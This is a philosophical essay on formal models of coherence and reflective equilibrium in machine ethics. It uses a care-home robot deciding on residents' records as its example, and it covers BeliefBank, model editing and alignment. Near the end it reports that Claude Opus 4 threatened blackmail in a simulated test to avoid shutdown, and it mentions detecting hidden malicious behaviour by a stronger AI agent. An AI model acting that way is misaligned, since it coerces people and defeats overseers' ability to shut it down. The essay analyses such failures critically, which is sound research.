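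A program that searches all the divisions finds this answer whatever order it takes the elements in. Thagard and Verbeurgt also describe an incremental method, which places each element in turn on whichever side satisfies more weight, and they reject it because it depends so heavily on the order. If the robot accepts elements in a tie and considers Family first and Choice second, it accepts Family, rejects Choice, and then rejects both judgements as well. (The written version of their rule rejects elements in a tie, but their discussion of the example assumes that the program accepts the first one.)

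Searching every division is feasible only for small problems, since a hundred elements can be divided in more than 10³⁰ ways. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that maximizing coherence is NP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as checking consistency in propositional logic. They propose approximations instead. One, a neural network, did well in their tests but comes with no guarantee. Another, semidefinite programming, guarantees an expected score of at least 87.8% of the best possible score. But a division can score well and still give the wrong verdicts. In the care home, accepting Family alone scores 87.5% of the best and reverses all four decisions.

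A more serious limitation for maxims, which Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge, is that the framework can't represent an inconsistency among three or more elements if no two of them conflict. Log, Show and Confide are inconsistent in this way, so a program that maximized W would accept all three. A programmer could combine Log and Show into one element that conflicts with Confide, but only after finding the inconsistency by some other method.

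Thagard later applied the approach to ethics, where he thinks several kinds of coherence interact, including deductive relations, explanatory relations, and the fit between actions and goals. Sindhu Joseph, Carles Sierra and colleagues used it in 2010 to model software agents deciding whether to adopt a norm. In their case study, an agent that maximizes coherence decides to violate a norm. Levent Yilmaz and colleagues described their 2017 coherence-driven model of ethical decision-making as a model of reflective equilibrium. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Beisbart, Betz and Brun object that this model doesn't compare the agent's commitments with a separate theory, and so misses the core of reflective equilibrium.

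### Adjusting commitments and a theory

In Beisbart and colleagues' model, an agent has a set of *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, a set of principles. Both come from a fixed pool of sentences that contains the negation of each of its members. A list of valid arguments determines which sentences imply which others. The pool and the arguments together form a *dialectical structure*. A theory must be consistent with all the arguments. Commitments only have to avoid including both a sentence and its negation, so an agent can start with judgements that conflict in ways she hasn't noticed.

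The model scores a combination of commitments and theory by three measures:

- *Account* (A) measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- *Systematicity* (S) is higher when the theory derives many sentences from few principles.
- *Faithfulness* (F) measures how many of the initial commitments the agent has kept.

Let N be the number of sentences in the pool, counting each sentence and its negation as one. Then:

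A = 1 − (a/N)²

S = 1 − ((k − 1)/m)²

F = 1 − (f/N)²

Here a is a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, plus 0.3 for each implication of the theory that the agent hasn't accepted. The theory has k principles and implies m sentences, including the principles themselves, and f is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. The total score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

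Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F

The agent starts with her initial commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest score, Z. Then she holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that Z never falls and that the process always ends.

Their main illustration uses seven sentences. It has no subject matter, but it fits the care home if we add three judgements to the earlier four sentences:

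| Judgement | Under Choice | Under Family |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour: refuse to show Ruth's record to a neighbour, because she objects | implied | left open |
| Ruth: keep Ruth's record from her daughter, because she objects | implied | contradicted |
| Mei: show Mei's record to her daughter, because Mei has asked | implied | implied |
| Albert: show Albert's record to his son, although he objects | contradicted | implied |
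| Unconscious: show the record to the family if the resident is unconscious and left no instructions | left open | implied |

Suppose the robot starts with all five judgements. They don't contradict one another, but they respect Ruth's objection and override Albert's, so neither principle fits them all. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use (0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), the process runs as follows:

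1. The robot adopts a theory with two principles, Family and the judgement about the neighbour. Z is 0.970.
2. It brings its commitments into line with this theory, which reverses its judgement about Ruth. Z rises to 0.987.
3. It removes the judgement about the neighbour from the theory, because a theory with one principle is more systematic. Z rises to 0.991.
4. It drops the judgement about the neighbour from its commitments too, since the theory no longer implies it. Z rises to 0.992, and nothing changes after that.

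The robot now shows Ruth's record to her daughter. But at the first step, Choice and the judgement about unconscious residents would have made an equally good theory, and the model breaks such ties at random. If the draw had gone the other way, the robot would have ended up with Choice and kept the record from the daughter, an outcome with the same score.

Another example from the same paper shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose the home respects Albert's objection as well as Ruth's. Choice now fits every judgement except the one about unconscious residents, which it does not cover. The robot can drop that judgement, which lowers the faithfulness score by 1/49; keep it without an explanation, which lowers the account score by 1/49; or add it to the theory as a second principle, which lowers the systematicity score by 1/49. No other combination does better, so the best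 state is the one that lowers the measure with the smallest weight. (This is a derivation from the formulas.) With the weights above, that measure is faithfulness, so the robot drops the judgement, though a nurse might well think it the soundest of the five.

### How well the process works in simulations

Because the agent never changes her theory and her commitments in the same step, the process can end in a state that is not the best available. Beisbart and colleagues measured how often it reaches the best state in two sets of 500 simulations. When they varied the initial commitments at random in the seven-sentence example, 95% of the end points had the highest possible score, compared with 88% when they varied the weights instead.

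A stricter target is a *full* reflective equilibrium, in which the score is the highest possible and the commitments are exactly what the theory implies. Of the end points with the highest score, 75% met this standard in the first set of simulations and 65% in the second.

These results come from a single dialectical structure. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a much larger test with 200 random structures of six to nine sentences, twenty starting points for each, and 36 combinations of weights. They compared the original model with three variants. In some, the measures fall in proportion to the penalties rather than to their squares, and in some the agent changes her attitude to only one sentence at a time. In the chapter *Global Optima and Fixed Points*, they report these averages:

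| Variant | End points with the best possible score | Best states that the process reached |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% |
| Proportional penalties | 73% | 33% |
| One sentence at a time | 33% | 27% |
| One sentence at a time, proportional penalties | 45% | 14% |

The variants that change one sentence at a time matter most for a working machine. In the original model, the agent compares every possible set of commitments at each step. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, notes that a realistic application can easily involve a hundred sentences, which allow 3¹⁰⁰ sets of commitments, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A care robot would therefore have to use something like the one-sentence method. Freivogel and Cacean found that this method's end points were less often the best as the number of sentences grew, but the results varied greatly with the combination of weights,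 and with some combinations the method did as well as the original.

Even a perfect search would often leave the robot with a choice, since the chapter *General Ensemble Properties* reports that 58% of the simulated cases had more than one best state. Full equilibrium was rare. *Full RE States* reports it at about 9% of the original model's end points. Freivogel and Cacean don't think this rarity is a reason to reject a model, since a less complete fit may be good enough for someone who is only trying to make up her mind.

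In an earlier study, Freivogel tested whether the method leads to agreement. He generated 13,000 random structures with seven sentences and gave each one two random sets of initial commitments, for 26,000 starting points. He chose weights that made full equilibrium likely, and about half of the starting points (13,621) led to at least one full equilibrium. Of these, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. The other 23% had several possible end points because of ties, so two agents with the same judgements, arguments and weights could reach different results.

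Different starting points usually led to different equilibria. In 2,444 structures, each of the two starting points led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only 648 (27%). Freivogel thinks this rate is respectable for random inputs, but he concludes that the method can't be expected to give a unique result.

He found more support for a weaker kind of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if an agent could hold both without contradiction. At the start, 7% of the pairs were compatible, and at the end 31% were. Part of this gain comes from agents removing contradictions from their own commitments, because an inconsistent set is incompatible with every other set. The average similarity between the two sets also rose slightly.

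Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion with their own model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. Each agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but a community of agents has surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria. A company that supplied robots to many homes, and let each robot start from the judgements of its home's staff, should therefore expect the robots' policies to differ.

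### Whether the order of judgements still matters

Critics such as Daniel Bonevac have argued that the result of reflective equilibrium depends on the order in which a reasoner makes her adjustments. Freivogel notes that in the model of Beisbart and colleagues, order matters only when candidates tie, because at each step the agent compares all possible theories or all possible sets of commitments. But the model assumes that the agent has all her initial judgements at the start. A care robot receives judgements over months or years, so the effect of order depends on what it stores.

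Suppose the robot in the east wing learns the judgements about the neighbour, Ruth and Mei in January. Choice implies all three, so the robot adopts Choice and everything that follows from it. In February it learns the judgements about Albert and about unconscious residents. If it treats January's equilibrium as its new starting point and replaces only what the new judgements flatly contradict, it keeps Choice and again respects Albert's objection. The robot in the west wing receives the same judgements in a different order, with Mei, Albert and the unconscious resident in January and the other two in February. It adopts Family in January and keeps it. By March, both robots have received the same five judgements, and they give opposite answers to Ruth's daughter. (These results come from applying the formulas with the weights above.)

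The robots can avoid this by storing the original judgements and starting again from all of them whenever a new one arrives. In March they then face the same five-judgement problem, whatever happened in January. Choice and Family tie in that problem, so a random draw could still lead the robots to different results. A robot would do better to report the tie and ask the manager. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether an agent should follow up every tied option rather than settle ties by chance.

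If the machine adjusts the whole set at once, the result therefore depends on the starting judgements, the weights and the handling of ties rather than on the order of the maxims. This improves on the one-by-one procedure because staff and families can examine the starting judgements and argue about them, though they would find it harder to argue about weights of 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method itself requires particular weights, whether the weights depend on the subject, or whether each agent may choose her own.

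One of their proofs makes the weights a little easier to choose. If several combinations of weights give the same best states, so does every combination that lies between them. A programmer who has only a rough idea of the right weights can therefore test the extremes of a plausible range. If the best states are the same at every extreme, the exact weights within the range don't affect which states are best.

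### Coherence among prejudices

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that making beliefs more coherent doesn't justify them unless some of them are credible to begin with, and not merely believed. The model of Beisbart and colleagues illustrates his point. Suppose a robot's only initial judgements are that it should sedate residents who complain and tell their families all is well. Both follow from one principle, "do whatever keeps the ward quiet". If the robot adopts that principle and everything it implies, it scores the maximum for account, systematicity and faithfulness, so Z is 1 whatever the weights. A home that respects both Ruth's and Albert's objections can't reach that score, because one of its sensible judgements doesn't fit its principle.

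Defenders of reflective equilibrium usually reply that initial judgements already have some credibility. Beisbart and colleagues give this as one of two reasons for measuring faithfulness. The other is that an agent who moves too far from her initial commitments has changed the subject. On this view, coherence combines and strengthens existing justification rather than creating it from nothing, and a set that has stayed close to credible judgements inherits their support.

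The reply is plausible for judgements by nurses who know the residents and have nothing to gain from the answer. It doesn't help with the quiet ward, because the faithfulness score rewards closeness to the initial judgements whether or not they are credible. The published model also gives every initial judgement the same weight. Beisbart and colleagues say they could easily add different weights, but someone would still have to decide which judgements should count for more.

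Rawls dealt with this by admitting only *considered judgements*, which people make in conditions that favour good judgement, such as when they are calm and have no personal stake. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that even this weak filter is unnecessary, and that the method is more plausible without it. That may be true of people. An adult who judges that sedating residents for complaining is fine also has thousands of other judgements about pain, honesty and old age, and many of them conflict with it. A robot has only the judgements somebody has entered, so without a filter it is much less likely to correct a bad one.

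Thagard and Verbeurgt admit the problem is worse in ethics than in science. In science, a coherence theory can give priority to observations and experiments, which are partly caused by the world they describe. They find it less obvious what could play this role for a moral judgement such as "it is permissible to eat some animals but not people".

Freivogel's simulations also show how much the starting point matters. He ran the process from all 2,186 possible starting points in each of 30 random structures. In the median structure, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but to only 22 different ones. This counts against the charge that the method allows any set of beliefs. Yet in every structure, each sentence appeared in some full equilibrium and its negation in another. An agent with suitable initial commitments could therefore justify either side of any question.

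Freivogel thinks people who discover such a disagreement should take it as a reason to reconsider. The agents in his simulations never learn of each other's results. The robots in the two wings could compare theirs, but if both had started from the same manager's prejudices, the comparison would give them no reason to reconsider.

### Holding the categorical imperative fixed

A Kantian can exclude the quiet ward more directly, since the sedation maxim and the lie to families both fail the universalization test. But this works only if the machine isn't free to give up the test. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that the method expects people to revise their beliefs at all levels, unlike foundationalist approaches that treat some moral beliefs as unrevisable. If the categorical imperative is one principle among others, the machine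 will drop it whenever a different theory fits the staff's judgements better, as one might if the staff approved of many convenient lies. Kant held that the moral law is necessary for every rational being, so he could not accept that its authority depends on the staff's judgements.

The obvious remedy is to hold the categorical imperative fixed and let everything else change. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's terms, this makes the problem *foundational*, because the program accepts some elements as justified in themselves. Beisbart and colleagues describe two ways to fix a background theory in their model. The programmer can count an argument as valid if it is valid given the theory, or store the theory separately and prevent the agent's commitments and principles from contradicting its consequences.

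The first way gives incomplete protection. The model requires the agent's theory to be consistent with the arguments, but it requires her commitments only to avoid flat contradictions. If account has a low weight, the best state can include a commitment that the fixed theory rules out, with a small loss of score. For a Kantian machine, it would be safer to remove every maxim that fails the universalization test from the pool before the search begins. No combination of weights could then bring it back. (This, too, is a derivation from the model's rules.)

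The machine would still have plenty of use for reflective equilibrium, because maxims that pass the test can conflict, as Log, Show and Confide may. The home's judgements about Ruth, Mei and Albert are relevant to which of the three should give way. The machine could revise those maxims and judgements freely without ever reconsidering the law that limits them.

In practice, the machine holds fixed a programmer's formalization of the moral law, together with background facts. Singh's version permits John Doe to lie if his maxim mentions his name, and a programmer who notices this will want to change the formula rather than approve of the lie. Singh already did something close to reflective equilibrium, with the formula as the principle, by judging formalizations partly on whether they agreed with independent expectations, such as that obligations never contradict each other.

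The robot could sensibly treat its current formula as fixed while the programmers remain free to correct it between versions. A critic could object that this makes the categorical imperative revisable. A Kantian can answer that the programmers are revising their statement of the law, and that Kant claimed necessity only for the law itself. This answer is convincing when they repair a loophole like John Doe's, but would be much less so if they changed the formula because the staff found honesty inconvenient. The program can't distinguish the two cases unless the programmers record their reasons.

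## Language models that store and revise their judgements

The programs described so far need a person to put every maxim and background fact into logical form. A *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, can work with ordinary sentences. It could propose maxims, judge whether they conflict, or hold the accepted set in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But the model's design does not guarantee that its answers are consistent.

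Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, report the answers that Delphi, a language model built to give moral verdicts, produced about a cat and a dog that could not both survive. Its answers were that it is wrong to hurt the cat to save the dog, to hurt the dog to save the cat, or to let both die. If there are no other options, these verdicts rule out every option. Any two of them are compatible, but all three together are not, as with Log, Show and Confide.

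### A memory and a solver

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) probably describes the design closest to a machine with a set of accepted maxims. It leaves a language model unchanged and adds an external memory of the model's answers. The memory stores each sentence with a true or false label and a weight between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence. A separate list holds weighted rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail".

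After each batch of questions, a *weighted MaxSAT* solver searches for the way to label all the stored sentences true or false that has the lowest total penalty. Reversing one of the model's answers adds that answer's weight (multiplied by a scaling factor) to the penalty, and breaking a rule adds the rule's weight. For example, the model had answered that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate, which one rule excludes. The solver reversed the answer about vertebrates, because the model had also answered that a pine is a tree, and labelling "a pine is a plant" false would have broken several other rules.

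The system can also add earlier answers to a new question. On its own, the model answered that swallows have gills. When the system added the stored sentence "a swallow is not a fish" to the question, the model answered correctly.

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules drawn mostly from a database of common knowledge. After the last of ten batches, the results were:

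| Method | Accuracy (F1, %) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With reminders of relevant answers | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalizes both calling false sentences true and missing true ones. Consistency is the share of applicable rules that the stored answers obey. The solver enforces these rules, so high consistency is unsurprising. The gain in accuracy is also not fully independent of the rules. Kassner and colleagues labelled some sentences by hand and used the rules to infer the other labels, which gave an advantage to answers that obey the rules.

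The language model was Macaw, from 2021, which accepted sentences such as "a poodle is a bathroom". A current model would probably make fewer such errors for the solver to repair, so the figures are a poor guide to what the design would add today.

### Storing maxims in the memory

A programmer could store maxims in place of facts about animals. Suppose the language model endorses Log with weight 0.9, Show with 0.8 and Confide with 0.7, and a rule states that the robot can't follow all three. If breaking the rule costs 1, the solver drops Confide, which costs only 0.7. It can handle this three-way conflict, which the constraints of Thagard and Verbeurgt could not represent. But if breaking the rule costs 0.6, the cheapest solution is to keep all three maxims and break the rule. A robot that has to act needs the rule to be unbreakable, and MaxSAT solvers allow for that. (This and the next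 example are derivations from the way the solver works.)

The weights that serve as an entrenchment ranking here come from the language model's confidence in its own answers. That confidence is a weak basis for deciding whether Ruth keeps her secret, since the model might be less confident about Confide only because few of its training texts discuss confidentiality.

Small weights can also add up. BeliefBank's solver reversed a correct answer, that a rat is not a cat, because rats catch mice, have tails and share other features with cats. The rules linking these features to cats were each weak, but together they outweighed a strong rule. In the care home, ten housekeeping maxims with weight 0.1 each might all conflict with answering call bells, which has weight 0.9. Refusing the ten would carry a total penalty of 1.0, so the solver would instead drop the maxim about call bells, for a penalty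 of 0.9. A protected core, as in screened revision, would prevent this.

Someone also has to supply the rule that Log, Show and Confide conflict. Kassner and colleagues suggest asking the language model for such rules, which would save labour but add errors. The robot might then miss a real conflict, or give up a good maxim because of an imaginary one. It would be safer for the language model to propose a conflict and for a program such as Isabelle to try to prove it. A person would still need to check that the formal version of each maxim means the same as the original sentence.

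The solver works on all the raw answers together, so without reminders the order of the questions doesn't affect the final labels, except when there are ties. Reminders make the order matter. When the model had wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, and the system reminded it of this, it changed its correct answer that a poodle is a dog. Kassner and colleagues tried removing the effect of order by asking every question first, then asking each again with reminders from all the other answers. Accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 79.5% for the step-by-step version. They attribute the difference to the step-by-step version's reminders, which came from answers that earlier reminders had already improved.

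A person can also improve the memory by correcting it. In a brief trial, after the first batch, someone corrected the wrong answers, about six on average. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each two points higher, not counting the corrections. A manager who checked a robot's first few maxims might get a similar benefit, provided the rules connecting them to later ones were sound.

### Training a model on its own judgements

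Betz and Richardson put the revision inside the model. They started from an explanation of why language models contradict themselves. If a model's confidence in a sentence follows the share of training texts that assert it, that confidence is like the result of a separate vote on each sentence. Such votes can produce contradictory results even when every voter is consistent, which is known as the *discursive dilemma*.

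Log, Show and Confide fit this explanation, although the example is not Betz and Richardson's. Suppose one nurse accepts Log and Show, another accepts Log and Confide, and a third accepts Show and Confide. Each nurse is consistent, but two of the three accept each maxim. A model that learned the majority view of each maxim from their notes would therefore accept all three.

To test the explanation, Betz and Richardson simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some items from a set of 200, which we can picture as people ordered by height. The authors wrote in an artificial language that can express only "a is taller than b" and "a is shorter than b". Betz and Richardson then trained a new T5 network on 100,000 texts from each society.

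Some of these models violated up to one in five of the tested constraints, for instance by ranking a above b, b above c and c above a. Models tended to contain more contradictions when their authors' votes contained more (r = 0.54). Betz and Richardson take this as strong support for their explanation, though the correlation leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained.

They then trained each model on its own writing for 600 steps. At each step, the model continued 200 prompts made from sentences in which it had high confidence. A program kept the texts that the model scored highest, hid the words for "taller" and "shorter", and trained the model to fill them in. Among models that learned from 15 authors with widely differing views and a limited range of expression, the share of violated constraints fell from roughly 15% to under 4%. Extra training on the authors' original texts brought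 no comparable improvement.

No part of the program enforced consistency. The models had learned patterns of inference from the authors, so the texts the models wrote sometimes reached conclusions they otherwise had little confidence in. Training on those conclusions raised that confidence, and the changes became smaller over time.

This is a limited version of reflective equilibrium because it has no separate principles for the judgements to fit. The experiment also had no correct ranking, so it can't show that the revised judgements were more accurate. The training spreads its changes through the model's parameters, so it leaves no record of which of the conflicting judgements was revised or why.

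Betz and Richardson leave open whether their results carry over to natural language. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) addresses part of that question. It presents a formal account of reflective equilibrium with algorithms that run on large language models, and links equilibrium to greater accuracy and truthfulness, both in theory and in experiments. These results are encouraging for questions with known answers, but there is no known answer to the conflict between Ruth and her daughter.

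### Editing a judgement in a trained model

Developers can also change a single answer directly through *model editing*, in which they adjust a trained model's parameters so that a given prompt produces a new answer. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is a form of belief revision and therefore has the same unsolved problems.

An edit often leaves several possibilities open. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both might be American or both Canadian, and no accepted theory determines how likely each is. Edits also come without context, so a developer who enters "The Space Needle is in London" gives the model no source or evidence for the claim. It is also unclear whether a language model has one set of beliefs or reproduces the beliefs of different speakers in different contexts. If it reproduces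 different speakers' beliefs, an edit may change its answers in one context but not in others.

Hase and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training a language model from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitting an ideal Bayesian reasoner to the same data. They then made the same edits to both and compared the resulting probabilities. The language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian reasoner's, and its edits carried over poorly to related facts.

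Maxims are harder still, because a Bayesian reasoner can't supply the right answer for comparison. Suppose the home edits a model to leave confided remarks out of the log it shows to families. The purpose of Confide suggests that the model should also leave them out when it phones a relative, but probability theory can't help decide this. Missing context also matters more for maxims. "You may show Ruth's record to her daughter" is a reason to act if Ruth says it, but barely a reason if her daughter does.

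Hase and colleagues want editing methods to work for any belief, even that the moon is made of cheese, so that researchers can test the methods on the hardest cases. An editor that powerful would install the lie to families as easily as it would install Confide. A Kantian machine would have to run the universalization test before the edit, because editing has no step for rejecting a maxim.

### Revision and order in newer models

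*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) provides evidence that language models can improve their judgements by revising them. The study tested three small models from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) on estimating a physical quantity, matching a human verdict in an expert evaluation, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by a stronger AI agent, and forecasting. When the models deliberated, their individual judgements improved, and their group judgements were better than a simple combination of separate answers.

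In all of these, the researchers could check the answers against a fact, an outcome or a human verdict. A group of models that discussed Confide might also come to agree, but this could be because they had all learned from the same texts. The study does not show that deliberation improves moral judgements.

It also leaves open whether a current model would judge Ruth's case differently just after judging Albert's. Researchers could test this with the design Schwitzgebel and Cushman used on people, presenting Ruth's case first in half the sessions and Albert's first in the other half, and starting each session afresh. They would have to repeat each order many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

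A robot could avoid one source of order effects by judging every case in a new session, with the accepted maxims always listed in the same order. It would then lose the reminders that helped in BeliefBank. The order of the list might also influence its verdicts, so a tester should shuffle the list and see whether the verdicts change.

### Alignment as reflective equilibrium

*Alignment* means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) argues that current alignment methods already resemble wide reflective equilibrium and would be easier to justify if developers followed it deliberately. He compares the raw training text to a person's first moral reactions, people's ratings of the model's answers to considered judgements, and the trained model's behaviour to principles.

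The comparison is looser than it first appears. Some developers give a model a *constitution*, a written list of principles that it uses to criticize and revise its answers. Brophy counts draft constitutional principles as considered judgements, finished ones as moral principles, and constitutions as background theories. If one document can fill all three roles, alignment's fit with the scheme is not strong evidence for the comparison.

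Brophy's criticism of current practice is more useful: developers typically train a model to fit its constitution, whereas in reflective equilibrium a hard case can also be a reason to revise a principle. He proposes scoring how well a model's verdicts fit its constitution and various ethical theories. If the score stayed low, people would review the constitution.

The care home example shows two difficulties with this proposal. First, a program that compared each verdict with one principle at a time would miss the clash between Log, Show and Confide. Second, the home can raise the score by changing either the verdicts or the principles. If the robot keeps telling families that all is well, the home can remove the contradiction by deleting the principle of honesty instead of correcting the robot. Brophy relies on background theories and human oversight to prevent such revisions, whereas a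 Kantian would hold the universalization test fixed.

Brophy accepts that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting. His argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiment. An informative experiment would compare two models that are identical except that one is trained with a fixed constitution and the other with a constitution that people revise after each round of hard cases. Both would be tested on cases that were not used in training or revision.

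### Forming maxims for Kant's test

In the other 2025 proposal, Sanwoolu proposes that transformer models have a functional equivalent of the practical judgement people use to form maxims. One argument is based on how a transformer uses the surrounding words to distinguish the two meanings of "lies" in "speak no lies" and "he lies down". Sanwoolu compares this with placing a particular case under a general concept, which is how Kant describes judgement. The comparison seems reasonable for language, but recognizing that a sentence is about lying is much easier than recognizing which facts about a lie matter morally.

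Sanwoolu illustrates the proposal with two questions to Gemini, Google's language model, in 2024. Harry has baked bread in an inefficient oven. Asked for his maxim, Gemini suggested that Harry would use such an oven even though it wastes energy, and judged that this could not be a universal law. Asked for alternatives, it gave three:

- He will use whatever appliances he has, however inefficient. Gemini judged that this probably fails.
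- He will use the oven because he can't afford a better one. Gemini judged that this might pass or fail.
- He will use it this once and work towards a more sustainable solution. Gemini judged that this is more likely to pass.

The question didn't mention Harry's finances, so Gemini added that circumstance itself in the second alternative, though Sanwoolu treats that alternative as a sign of sensitivity to context. Gemini produced four maxims for one act, with verdicts ranging from forbidden to probably permissible, and had no basis for choosing among them. This is the tailoring problem again, since "this once" is the sort of clause someone might add to escape a duty.

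Gemini also applied the test badly, as Sanwoolu partly acknowledges. It rejected the first alternative because universal inefficiency would have bad consequences, without finding a contradiction in what Harry wills. Sanwoolu describes the answers as a simulation driven by statistical patterns and doesn't claim they show moral deliberation.

Sanwoolu favours Sabina Vaccarino Bremner's account of judgement, which suggests a better experiment. An agent with a maxim of keeping promises learns that someone extracted a promise of $5,000 under duress, and revises the maxim to allow for duress. Researchers could give a model many pairs of cases that differ in one fact, some morally relevant and some not. A model with something like practical judgement should change its maxim for duress but not for the promiser's name. Two questions about one loaf of bread can't show whether a model makes this distinction,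 and the model that answered them is now out of date.

Sanwoolu also proposes training a model on examples of how a Kantian agent forms and tests maxims, but doesn't carry out the training. Someone would first have to produce the examples, and Kantians disagree about which maxims pass.

### Stored maxims and behaviour

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes resorted to blackmail in a simulated test, threatening to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Brophy interprets this as a failure of equilibrium between the model's principles and its judgements under pressure. Whatever the cause, checking the written principles for contradictions would not have found the problem, because the fault was in the model's behaviour.

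BeliefBank's consistency score likewise covers only stored answers, and Betz and Richardson measured a model's confidence in missing words. Neither measure covers actions, such as a care robot opening records or sending messages. If a language model chooses these actions without consulting the accepted maxims, the robot may still let Ruth's daughter read about the pills, even if a solver has made the maxims perfectly consistent.

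The home could use an ordinary program to compare each proposed action with the accepted maxims and block any action that violates them. For example, the program might refuse to release any entry marked confidential. But a language model would probably do the marking, and it might recognize a confidence when Ruth says "don't tell my daughter" but miss one when she only lowers her voice and says "this is between us". The robot would then treat similar remarks differently even though its maxims had not changed.

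The home therefore has to test behaviour separately, by staging the same case in different words and checking what the robot does. Good behaviour in those trials would not prove the maxims consistent either. A robot that had accepted Log, Show and Confide could behave well for years if no family asked for a log containing a confidence.
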